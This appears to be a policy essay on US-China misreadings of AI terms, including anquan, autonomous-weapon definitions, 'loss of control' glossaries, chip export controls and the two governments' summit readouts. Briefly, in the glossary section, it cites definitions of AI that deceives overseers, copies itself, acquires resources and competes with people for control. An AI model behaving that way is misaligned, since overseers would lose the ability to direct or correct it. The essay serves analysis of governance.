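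The phrase also does not specify how much China will spend or how soon it expects results, so it cannot by itself show whether China is racing to build AGI. Qian warns against treating the appearance of such terms as a measure of determination. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), in which records of an AI agent's work feed back into its training. Many American researchers would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the institute did not use the Chinese term for it (递归自我改进), so an analyst searching for that term would have missed the work.

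Chinese translators have a similar problem with "Super Intelligence". A literal translation suggests machines that surpass human ability, but the Trump administration uses the term to mean AI of every kind.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns unintended harm, while security suggests protection against an enemy. Compounds often make the meaning clear. For example, *guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security, and *shengchan anquan* (生产安全) is safety at work. When *anquan* is paired only with "AI", the author may mean safety, security or both.

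The stock Chinese policy phrase 安全、可靠、可控 can be translated as either "safe, reliable and controllable" or "secure, reliable and manageable", and English versions of Chinese statements have used both sets of terms. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to a United Nations (UN) expert group in August 2022, describes acceptable weapons in its English text as usable in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner". *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), an English glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS), translates the same passage as "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably". In November 2022, Xinhua (2022) reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable", in the published English translation. An American who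 compared the August and November wording might conclude that China had stopped worrying about hostile interference and started worrying about accidents, when the difference may lie only in the translation.

Translating *anquan* as either "security" or "safety" loses part of its meaning. China's internet regulator requires an *anquan* assessment of some chatbots before their release. "Security assessment" sounds like political control, so an American official may see nothing in it to discuss. "Safety assessment" sounds like a test for dangerous behaviour, which may lead the same official to overestimate how much the two governments have in common. In practice, an assessor may look for both instructions for making a weapon and forbidden political opinions. This double meaning helps explain why specialists disagreed about the safety passage in Xi's speech.

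Translation into Chinese can erase a distinction that an English speaker drew on purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that the institute would focus on crime and national security. If a translator uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", the two names are identical in Chinese, and readers won't see the change of policy unless the translator adds the English.

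The English name a Chinese organisation chooses is a signal to foreigners. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders chose "safety", the word Britain and the United States had used for the first AI safety institutes. The choice suggests which foreign bodies they want as counterparts, though their priorities would show in the research they fund.

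If the context does not show which meaning is intended, the translator can write "safety/security (*anquan*)". Editors will want to remove this awkward phrase, but it is more accurate than guessing.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A reader can misunderstand even a perfect translation of "autonomous weapons" because the US and Chinese governments differ on which weapons count as autonomous.

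The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. In the text that DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, such a system, once activated, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that operators can override. The 2012 version said "human operator", and a suspicious reader in Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon dropped "human" because it meant to put machines in charge of other machines. But as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new directive defines an operator as a person. Checking a document's own definitions would prevent that mistake.

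China's working paper of 2022 lists five traits of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- lethality, meaning enough explosive or other means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination once the weapon has started;
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

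China proposed that states consider a legal ban on systems with all five. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and each country would regulate them according to its own circumstances.

Suppose an army has a small drone with a warhead. It flies to an area its operator has chosen, recognises armoured vehicles by their shape and attacks one without human approval. Its software does not change after launch. The operator watches on a screen and can recall it until the last few seconds. The second column of results below is for the same drone after jamming has cut the radio link.

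| Test | Drone with recall | Drone after the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| US definition | Met | Met |
| China: lethality | Met | Met |
| China: autonomy | Not met, because the operator keeps control | Met |
| China: impossibility of termination | Not met | Met |
| China: indiscriminate killing | Not met | Not met |
| China: evolution | Not met | Not met |
| Covered by China's proposed ban | No | No |

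To the Pentagon, this drone is an autonomous weapon in both cases. China's proposed ban would not cover it even when nobody can stop it, because it can still tell a tank from a bus and does not learn. A drone with all five traits would be of little use to an army, since it might attack the soldiers who launched it. A government can therefore support a ban on such weapons while giving up almost nothing it wants, so its support is weak evidence of its intentions. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls China's definition of the banned weapons "remarkably narrow" and finds that China kept it unchanged through the talks of 2025. He argues that it leaves out many of the autonomous weapons China is developing.

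A Chinese diplomat could fairly object that the ban is only half of the proposal. The drone with its link cut is not "acceptable" either, since the working paper requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". Many of the weapons that armies want fall between the paper's two categories. Even the meaning of "suspend" is uncertain. The Tsinghua CISS glossary translates the same requirement as allowing "human intervention", which might mean no more than the ability to change a target. The UN issued the working paper only in English, so checking which wording is closer to the Chinese requires finding the Chinese version that the glossary cites in a footnote.

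American terms leave room for manoeuvre too. The Pentagon's broad definition of autonomous weapons serves to regulate them, not to ban them, so it is not a promise of restraint. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that they had left this standard vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, so an analyst also needs to check which version a speaker means. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN committee voted for a resolution urging progress towards a binding agreement, while China abstained and the United States voted against. The vote shows that Washington was less willing than Beijing to endorse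 the idea, but not that Beijing would accept limits on weapons it wants.

A shared definition may be easier to reach than a shared ban. The provisional draft in *Rolling text* (2025), from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is much closer to the American definition than to China's five traits. In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). When a government says it supports a ban, it is still useful to ask which weapons, in service or in development, it would have to give up.

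### Two glossaries side by side

American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS have written parallel glossaries to show such differences. Each team writes its own definitions, so readers can see a disagreement that a joint text might have hidden.

The American glossary, Brookings (2024), appeared on 30 August 2024 and gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese team published its first glossary in 2024 and a second set after a meeting in Munich in February 2025. At that meeting, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them. Neither glossary binds a government. The American team draws on official publications where it can but disclaims any official authority. The first Chinese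 working group included two retired senior colonels and scholars from the National University of Defense Technology, so military usage probably informs its entries.

The newest pair of entries concerns "loss of control", in Chinese *shikong* (失控), one of the dangers Xi mentioned in his July speech. In the American entry, the term means that people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. In the Chinese entry, from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), it means either that people cannot effectively supervise the system and intervene, which is close to the American meaning, or that the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended.

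The second alternative makes the Chinese term much wider. If a hospital's AI started recommending the wrong dose of a drug, and staff noticed and switched it off within the hour, that would be a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the system did not do what people intended. Under the American definition it would be a malfunction, because the staff could oversee the system and stop it. The Chinese glossary also includes under "loss of control" the danger that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. If the two governments promised to tell each other about losses of control without defining the phrase, China could report events that Washington considered trivial and wonder why Washington reported so few.

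The term keeps its more dramatic meaning alongside the wider one. As a reference for its definition, the Chinese team quotes a passage from China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* about future AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and competes with people for control. This is close to what Western researchers fear from misalignment. The idea therefore appeared in Chinese governance documents before Xi's speech, though that doesn't show that the leadership shared it.

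Loss of control is poorly defined in both languages, which adds to the difficulty of translating it. The Chinese authors say that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. In English-language work, Müller and Snell (2026) found that even authors who discuss the subject at length often do not first establish what control is. Both teams were defining a term that their own colleagues had left open, so their entries are better evidence of how these experts think than of settled national usage.

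### Translation tools and machine errors

For terms outside the other glossaries, the most useful public reference is probably the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which Ben Murphy maintains for CSET. Each row gives a Chinese term, its pronunciation, an English translation with any alternatives, the translator's notes and the date of the last change. The notes are often the most valuable part. Murphy marks some translations as tentative, and for one company's AI model he explains that he took the English name from press reports because the company's website had none. The dates matter because usage changes. Murphy last changed the entry for "AI alignment" (AI对齐) in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but revised others in 2026. A list of this kind keeps a team of translators consistent, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake if they copy the first English term and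 ignore the alternatives.

Several projects translate whole documents. CSET and DigiChina cover plans and regulations, and newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Pekingnology cover interviews and commentary. When Pekingnology (2026) published a *People's Daily* interview with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, it kept the Chinese headline beside the English one, so readers can see that "human agency" stands for 人主体性, which another translator might have rendered as "human subjectivity". But all these projects choose texts that they expect foreigners to care about, so a reader who relies on them will see more of the striking statements and fewer of the dull documents in which a ministry shows what it normally means by a word.

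An analyst who has one afternoon to read fifty such documents will use machine translation. There seems to be no published study of how often it distorts AI policy texts, but there are documented cases of related errors, some of them made by people.

One mistranslation is in the Chinese glossary of risks. The Chinese text warns that terrorists could exploit AI's knowledge of weapons 如不能有效管控, "if it cannot be effectively controlled". The published English has "Without insufficient management", which literally means that the danger arises when management is sufficient. The sentence is fluent enough that a hurried reader could miss the error, but a second translator working back into Chinese would have caught the extra negative.

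Machine summaries can mislead by leaving things out. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, has a machine-generated summary, labelled "Use with caution", of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). According to this summary, China supports a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. An analyst who read only this summary could record China as supporting a ban without asking which weapons it would cover.

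Automatic transcription adds another risk, because the text may be wrong before anyone translates it. At a UN meeting in September 2026, a speaker praised the expert group for agreeing on possible measures to address LAWS, the abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) has "measures to address loss" instead, and it spells the chairman's name two ways within a few lines. The United Nations warns that such transcripts are not official records. A program translating this transcript into Chinese would probably turn "loss" into a word for damage or defeat, and a reader in Beijing would have little chance of guessing that the speaker meant weapons.

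## How American statements and chip controls are read in China

American officials who study Chinese plans also write export rules and give television interviews, which analysts in Beijing study in the same way. Unlike the officials, who know why they acted, the analysts have only the text, its date and whatever other Americans said that week. Before acting, a government should therefore use only that kind of evidence to write down the most hostile reading of its move that a competent foreign analyst could defend. This guards against the mistake Acheson and Truman made in 1950, when they assumed that Beijing already knew their aims were limited. A government can have good reasons for an unwelcome step, so the exercise may not change the decision, but it can change the date, wording or spokesman.

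### Why Washington is hard to read from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing first has to work out who makes American policy. The Commerce Department issues export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but other departments and the president's advisers compete to shape them. When BIS (2026) announced new chip restrictions in November 2026, its press release, unusually for an agency, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Earlier that month, according to CNN reporting relayed in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room.

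Elections add to the confusion because observers abroad cannot easily tell whether a step responds to voters or whether officials had long prepared it. The Republicans lost the midterms on 3 November 2026, for example, and the chip rule followed within two weeks.

American companies also argue about China policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two camps. Anthropic and many officials who favour a hard line want tighter controls while the United States still leads in computing power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to do without American chips. Huang holds no public office, but the president's support can make him look like a government spokesman. In November 2026 Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China, and returned after Trump lobbied Nvidia on his behalf.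 In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for Beijing because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China. Within about a week, an analyst in China could see the Commerce Department restrict chips and the president campaign for the best-known seller of them.

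The last difficulty is that the United States reverses its policies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. After Xi imposed sweeping curbs on rare earth exports, Washington agreed in October 2025 to suspend another rule, which had extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese firms. The Japan Times (2025) judged that Xi's curbs could limit new American export controls, a goal China had pursued for years.

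A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would trade away any of its controls for the right concession. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS has expanded its controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022, but that the long-term trend is clear. The official's conclusion would fit most six-month periods in those four years, but the controls have expanded over the period as a whole.

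### The H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to comply with earlier American restrictions. The Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025. On the night of 14 July, Nvidia said it would soon resume sales because the administration had signalled that it would grant the licences, according to a *Financial Times* text in *AIチップ輸出に立ちはだかる新たな壁* (2025), a post on the Japanese business English blog サクッと読める英文ビジネスニュース.

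Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC the next day. He said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and the idea was to sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He also linked the resumed sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio (2025).

Lutnick was speaking to Americans, which made his remark more informative to a Chinese analyst, and closer to an index than to a signal. An official who wanted to reassure or mislead China would hardly have chosen those words.

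On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

The evidence for what came next is weaker. The Hoover Institution (2025) lists a Bloomberg headline of 12 August that China was urging firms to avoid the H20. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarises a *Financial Times* report of 21 August that the internet regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry had worked together to discourage purchases because they found Lutnick's statements "insulting". The newspaper's sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the regulators' action, according to *China scrutiny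 of Nvidia chips sparked by ’insulting’ remarks from US official* (2025). Many outlets repeated this same report, so an analyst should count it once.

The insult is a believable motive. The word "addicted" has an ugly history in China, where Britain fought a war in the nineteenth century after Chinese officials tried to stop its merchants from selling opium. But OODA Loop, summarising the same report, notes that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years and that the remark intensified that effort. Another list from the Hoover Institution (2025) includes a Nikkei Asia headline of 21 August about Chinese cities aiming for 70 percent self-sufficiency in AI chips, a target that local governments would not adopt because of one interview.

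There is also evidence for the security motive. Besides the regulator's public summons, there was a security review of Nvidia's processors, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, during which the authorities urged Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* relays that report and another that DeepSeek's next model was delayed after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips. If so, Beijing pursued the policy even though it set back one of China's leading laboratories.

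Events in September also suggest that an insult about the H20 does not explain the campaign, because it spread to other products. Beijing announced that Nvidia had violated China's antitrust law. Days later the *Financial Times*, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the internet regulator had asked ByteDance, Baidu and others to stop testing a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D (Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

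Self-reliance is therefore the motive that has the most support, followed closely by security. The remark probably affected the timing, and it gave officials who already opposed the purchases something to quote. The insult is hard to separate from the other two motives. Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on its technology. That gave officials in Beijing a reason to favor Chinese chips even if they did not feel insulted, and the reason would have been just as strong if he had said it more politely.

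China's reluctance may also have been a way to bargain for a better chip. In late October Trump said he would talk to Xi about selling a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B30A, which is more powerful than the H20, according to GMF's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200. Chinese officials could have learned from this sequence that turning down a weak chip leads to the offer of a stronger one, though it doesn't prove that Beijing planned it.

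### "Winning the race" and the Genesis Mission

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, eight days after Lutnick's interview. The administration wanted to export complete packages of American AI technology to allies, enforce chip controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also told agencies to explore location checks on advanced chips to detect any that had reached a country of concern. An analyst who had just heard Lutnick would have seen that dependence on American technology was now presidential policy. The passage on location checks also made the Chinese regulator's summons of 31 July look less like a pretext, although tracking a chip's location is different from secretly controlling it.

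Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that wrote the Chinese glossaries, objects to the thinking behind such documents. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she writes that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. She does not name the Action Plan, though its title uses nearly the same phrase.

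Xiao makes her argument more fully in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that the race narrative hides how much the two countries' AI industries still share, rewards speed over safety, and deepens mistrust by encouraging policymakers to treat even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. She is describing a security dilemma that the narrative makes worse. She also identifies a danger specific to AI, that a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Her account also applies to Chinese readers of American policy, though she puts most of the burden of changing on Washington.

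In an executive order of 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, telling the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear fusion, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, an American commission had proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI a year earlier, and a Chinese analyst who remembered that could easily read the order as the government's acceptance of the proposal.

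Some Chinese theory would encourage that mistake. Lu Chuanying, writing in the same collection as Xiao, thinks the usual picture of AGI, in which companies build it and the state only supports or regulates them, is increasingly inadequate for a technology that demands so much investment under so much uncertainty. A reader who agreed would expect Washington to take a larger role sooner or later, and might see Genesis as the start. People quote the order's historical comparison, but its list of fields is better evidence of the programme's purpose.

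### A hopeful reading and a wary one

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, is more encouraged by the American record. He points out that the Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in 2024 and agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. Sun takes these steps as a signal that Washington recognises the need to work with China whichever party is in power. He also thinks that Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president leaves room to extend the nuclear agreement.

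Governments can promise cooperation without meaning it, so the statements alone do not justify much optimism. Washington's agreement at about the same time to suspend the rule on blacklisted firms is better evidence, because American officials had wanted that restriction. But Washington made the concession in a trade dispute, so it may show only that Trump values rare earths. Sun himself expects serious limits on cooperation over military AI.

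Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, is warier. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, reports her views. Cai thinks that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecure both may become. She favours exchanges on incident reporting, testing methods and other high-risk matters, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review systems that the United States defines alone.

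Cai worries most about how officials will use the word "security". She warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as security matters. If she is right, Chinese listeners may take an American proposal for talks on AI security as preparation for the next restriction.

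Cai's complaint is close to the official line. Xi made a similar one in his Shanghai speech, and analysts in China Daily's *US should not politicize tech, say experts* (2026) repeated it in October. Her agreement with her government is therefore weak evidence that the complaint is correct. But her list was specific enough to check against events, and six months later Washington restricted one of the items on it.

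### The restrictions of November 2026

Until November 2026, American rules allowed a Chinese company to rent time on Nvidia's most advanced chips in a Thai or Malaysian data centre (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The chips never entered China, so the limits on shipping them there did not apply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

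BIS filed its new rule on 16 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The clusters that train leading models contain tens of thousands of chips or more. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings.

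BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, and it narrowed the ways Chinese chip designers can use foreign factories. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms may still use the restricted computing power to run systems that recommend content, and may rent capacity in data centres inside the United States.

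The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that China was hosting. A drafter who had considered how Beijing would react would have noticed the timing.

### Policy, bargaining or bad faith

China's foreign ministry in effect accused Washington of bad faith. It called the restrictions economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The accusation rests on what Stan describes as an unwritten bargain, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting critical minerals. With no written terms, each government can sincerely believe that the other broke the bargain. American officials had already complained that China was sending rare-earth magnets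 too slowly.

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's spokesperson asked for consultation and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Because the threat was conditional, Beijing could decide later whether US actions had met the condition.

Two days after that statement, Xi received Trump warmly. He had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On 24 November the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China could have retaliated by letting the suspension end on 27 November, as scheduled. But the extension runs for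 only two months, to 27 January 2027, while the previous suspension lasted a year (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

Two Chinese scholars explained this restraint to The Straits Times. Zhou Mi, of the commerce ministry's research academy, treated the rule as the unsettled policy of a divided government. He said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was showing some patience while the United States decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University discussed China's response rather than the American motive. He said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, and that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American step goes further.

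The bargaining interpretation had been common a few months earlier. In July, Chinese analysts told reporters that a wave of American trade, technology and visa restrictions looked like a deliberate attempt to gain leverage before the September summit (Yang (2026), in *Will Donald Trump’s China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*). The November rule came even closer to a meeting, but it is an odd bargaining chip because Washington put it into force on the day of the talks instead of offering to hold it back. There was still time for a deal, however, since data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, the public can comment until 19 January and the trade truce runs out on 10 January.

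China's conduct fits Zhou's explanation best, but it doesn't prove that Xi shares it. Restraint is evidence of what a government wants to happen next, but only weak evidence of what it believes about the other side. A leader convinced of American bad faith might also have held back if he wanted calm abroad before the 2027 party congress and knew he could restore the minerals ban in January.

### Where the alarm is accurate

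American officials' reply to much of this criticism is that the controls are meant to hold back China's military use of AI. A Chinese analyst who concludes that Washington wants to limit Chinese power is therefore right. BIS describes its purpose as stopping the exploitation of sensitive technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security", and the rule applies to countries under an arms embargo. A glossary or better translation would not remove this disagreement, because the two governments want incompatible things.

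Chinese scholars supply some of the evidence for the American case. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that both countries have put AI at the core of their military plans, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. Qi also argues that the rivalry is more than a security dilemma, because each side hopes to use the technology to shift the balance in its favour, not just preserve it. If Qi is right, reassurance alone cannot do much, because each side's fear is partly justified.

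The controls reach well beyond the military, which weakens the American reply. The November rule applies to companies based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so a Chinese firm that designs medicines needs the same permission as one that works for the army. Washington can answer that the same model may serve civilian and military purposes and that inspectors cannot see inside a training run. But Morrison Foerster, a firm that advises companies on complying with these rules, describes the controls as aimed at frontier models for both civilian and military use, and at economic as well as military competition. Cai's worry about civilian AI matches how the controls work, even if the officials who wrote them sincerely have the military in mind.

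The exceptions also complicate the hostile reading. A government trying to deny China computing power would not let Chinese firms rent it in the United States. It might let them if it wanted to see what they were running and be able to cut them off, or if it still wanted them to depend on American technology, as Lutnick had said. Rhodium Group treats closing the overseas loopholes as a necessary first step towards either of two opposite policies. In one, Trump makes a deal that steers Chinese customers to American cloud companies, and the American lead in computing power shrinks from seven times China's total in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead in 2027 is twelve times instead of six. The analysts think an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most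 likely.

An official in Beijing therefore can't tell from the rule which policy Washington has chosen, and Washington may not have chosen one. The licences that BIS grants or refuses over the winter, and its treatment of the chips already running in Malaysia and Thailand, will be better evidence than anything in the November announcement.

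## Comparing the two governments' accounts of the same meeting

The dispute over the November chip rule was partly about what Trump and Xi had already promised each other. China's foreign ministry appealed to "common understandings", but no single public text records them. After the summits of May and September 2026, each government published its own account, or readout. Officials write readouts for several audiences, so a readout is both a record of the meeting and a signal about what they want others to think happened. Comparing the two readouts of a meeting shows which claims both governments were willing to make in public.

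### How to compare two readouts

The analyst first obtains the text that each government published, in the original language and in any official translation. Press reports help in finding these texts but often blend the two accounts. The analyst also notes the hour of publication and the type of document, since a written list of agreed points carries more weight than a minister's remark on television.

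The next step is to break both texts into clauses that each make one claim and put the matching clauses side by side. Some clauses will agree in substance, some will appear in only one text, and some will appear in both with different wording. Only the shared part counts as agreed. If one government writes that both will "end" a practice and the other writes "reduce", they have agreed to reduce it. A clause that only one government published may be true, but it is one government's claim about the other until other evidence supports it.

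### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit at 11:29 p.m. on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a Chinese-language list of eight points of consensus, about four and a half hours later. Each text has three sentences on the AI talks. The table gives the American text as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese text in its official English translation, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

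| Clause | White House | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" (人工智能对话) | Wording differs |
| Status of the talks | "established" | "agree on the establishment" (同意建立) | Wording differs |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same (风险和惠益) | Shared |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" (今年11月) | Wording differs |
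| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one (同意建立) | Shared, except for "SI" and "AI" |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Not in the list; the foreign ministry "respects" the American choice | American claim only |

The two governments therefore agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again no later than the end of November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. But neither passage gives an agenda or names an official in charge, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. "Incident" and 事件 are exact translations of each other, but the two governments could still have different events in mind, as the American and Chinese glossary teams did with "loss of control".

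The two dates overlap but differ. A meeting on 20 October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A meeting on 20 November would satisfy the Chinese text, but would satisfy the American one only if "by November" includes November. In the first week of November, an American who had read only the fact sheet might have thought China was late, although by China's account it still had more than three weeks.

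The Chinese original also suggests that "the next exchange" means a session of the new dialogue. The Chinese list has 下次对话, "the next dialogue", which repeats the word for "dialogue" from the name of the talks. The English versions don't show this repetition, because the American text and Xinhua's official translation both use "exchange". Yonhap, the South Korean agency, said in a report carried by The Korea Times that the phrase appeared to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen in November.

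"Next" implies an earlier session, which neither passage mentions. According to a Chinese state radio report, 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), the two sides held their first dialogue on AI just before the visit, as part of their trade consultations. This may explain the difference in the table between "established" and "agree on the establishment". Washington may have counted that first conversation as the start of the dialogue, or its drafters may have preferred to present a finished result.

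Some apparent differences between the two accounts came only from translation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a looser English text published three hours before the full one, has "transit fees" and "a trade council" where the full version has "tolls" and "the Board of Trade". An analyst working from the first version might have concluded that the governments disagreed about what they had set up. In the full version, the AI passage matches the American one almost word for word. Negotiators may have settled the English in advance, or Xinhua's translators may have consulted the fact sheet, which had been public for about ten hours. However, all three Chinese texts put the next meeting in November, so "in" was not one translator's mistake.

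China's eight points leave out several of the White House's claims on subjects other than AI, including that China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that the two countries are still working on shortages of rare earths. On Iran, the White House wrote that the country can never have a nuclear weapon, while China wrote that Iran "should honor its commitment" not to develop one. The two accounts again agree only on the weaker claim, which holds Iran to a promise it has already made.

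### The name "Super Intelligence"

Trump had been promoting "super intelligence" as a new name for AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On the Friday of the visit, he posted that Xi "seemed to like" the name, as webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reported. By that night, according to Berkowitz, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI". This was a stronger claim than the one made by Trump, who had been at the meeting.

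China's foreign ministry replied on the Saturday. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports in English that China "respects their choice of the term". The Chinese transcript, Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), has 尊重美方的提法, "respects the American side's formulation". Both versions attribute the term to the United States. The spokesperson added that the parties could discuss matters further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识). This could refer to AI in general, but in an answer about terminology it suggests that the leaders had not agreed on the name.

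The reporter in the transcript noted that the Americans had used the new term in presenting the results of the visit and asked for a comment, but did not ask whether Xi had agreed to it. The ministry could therefore decline to adopt the term without contradicting the White House the day after a state visit.

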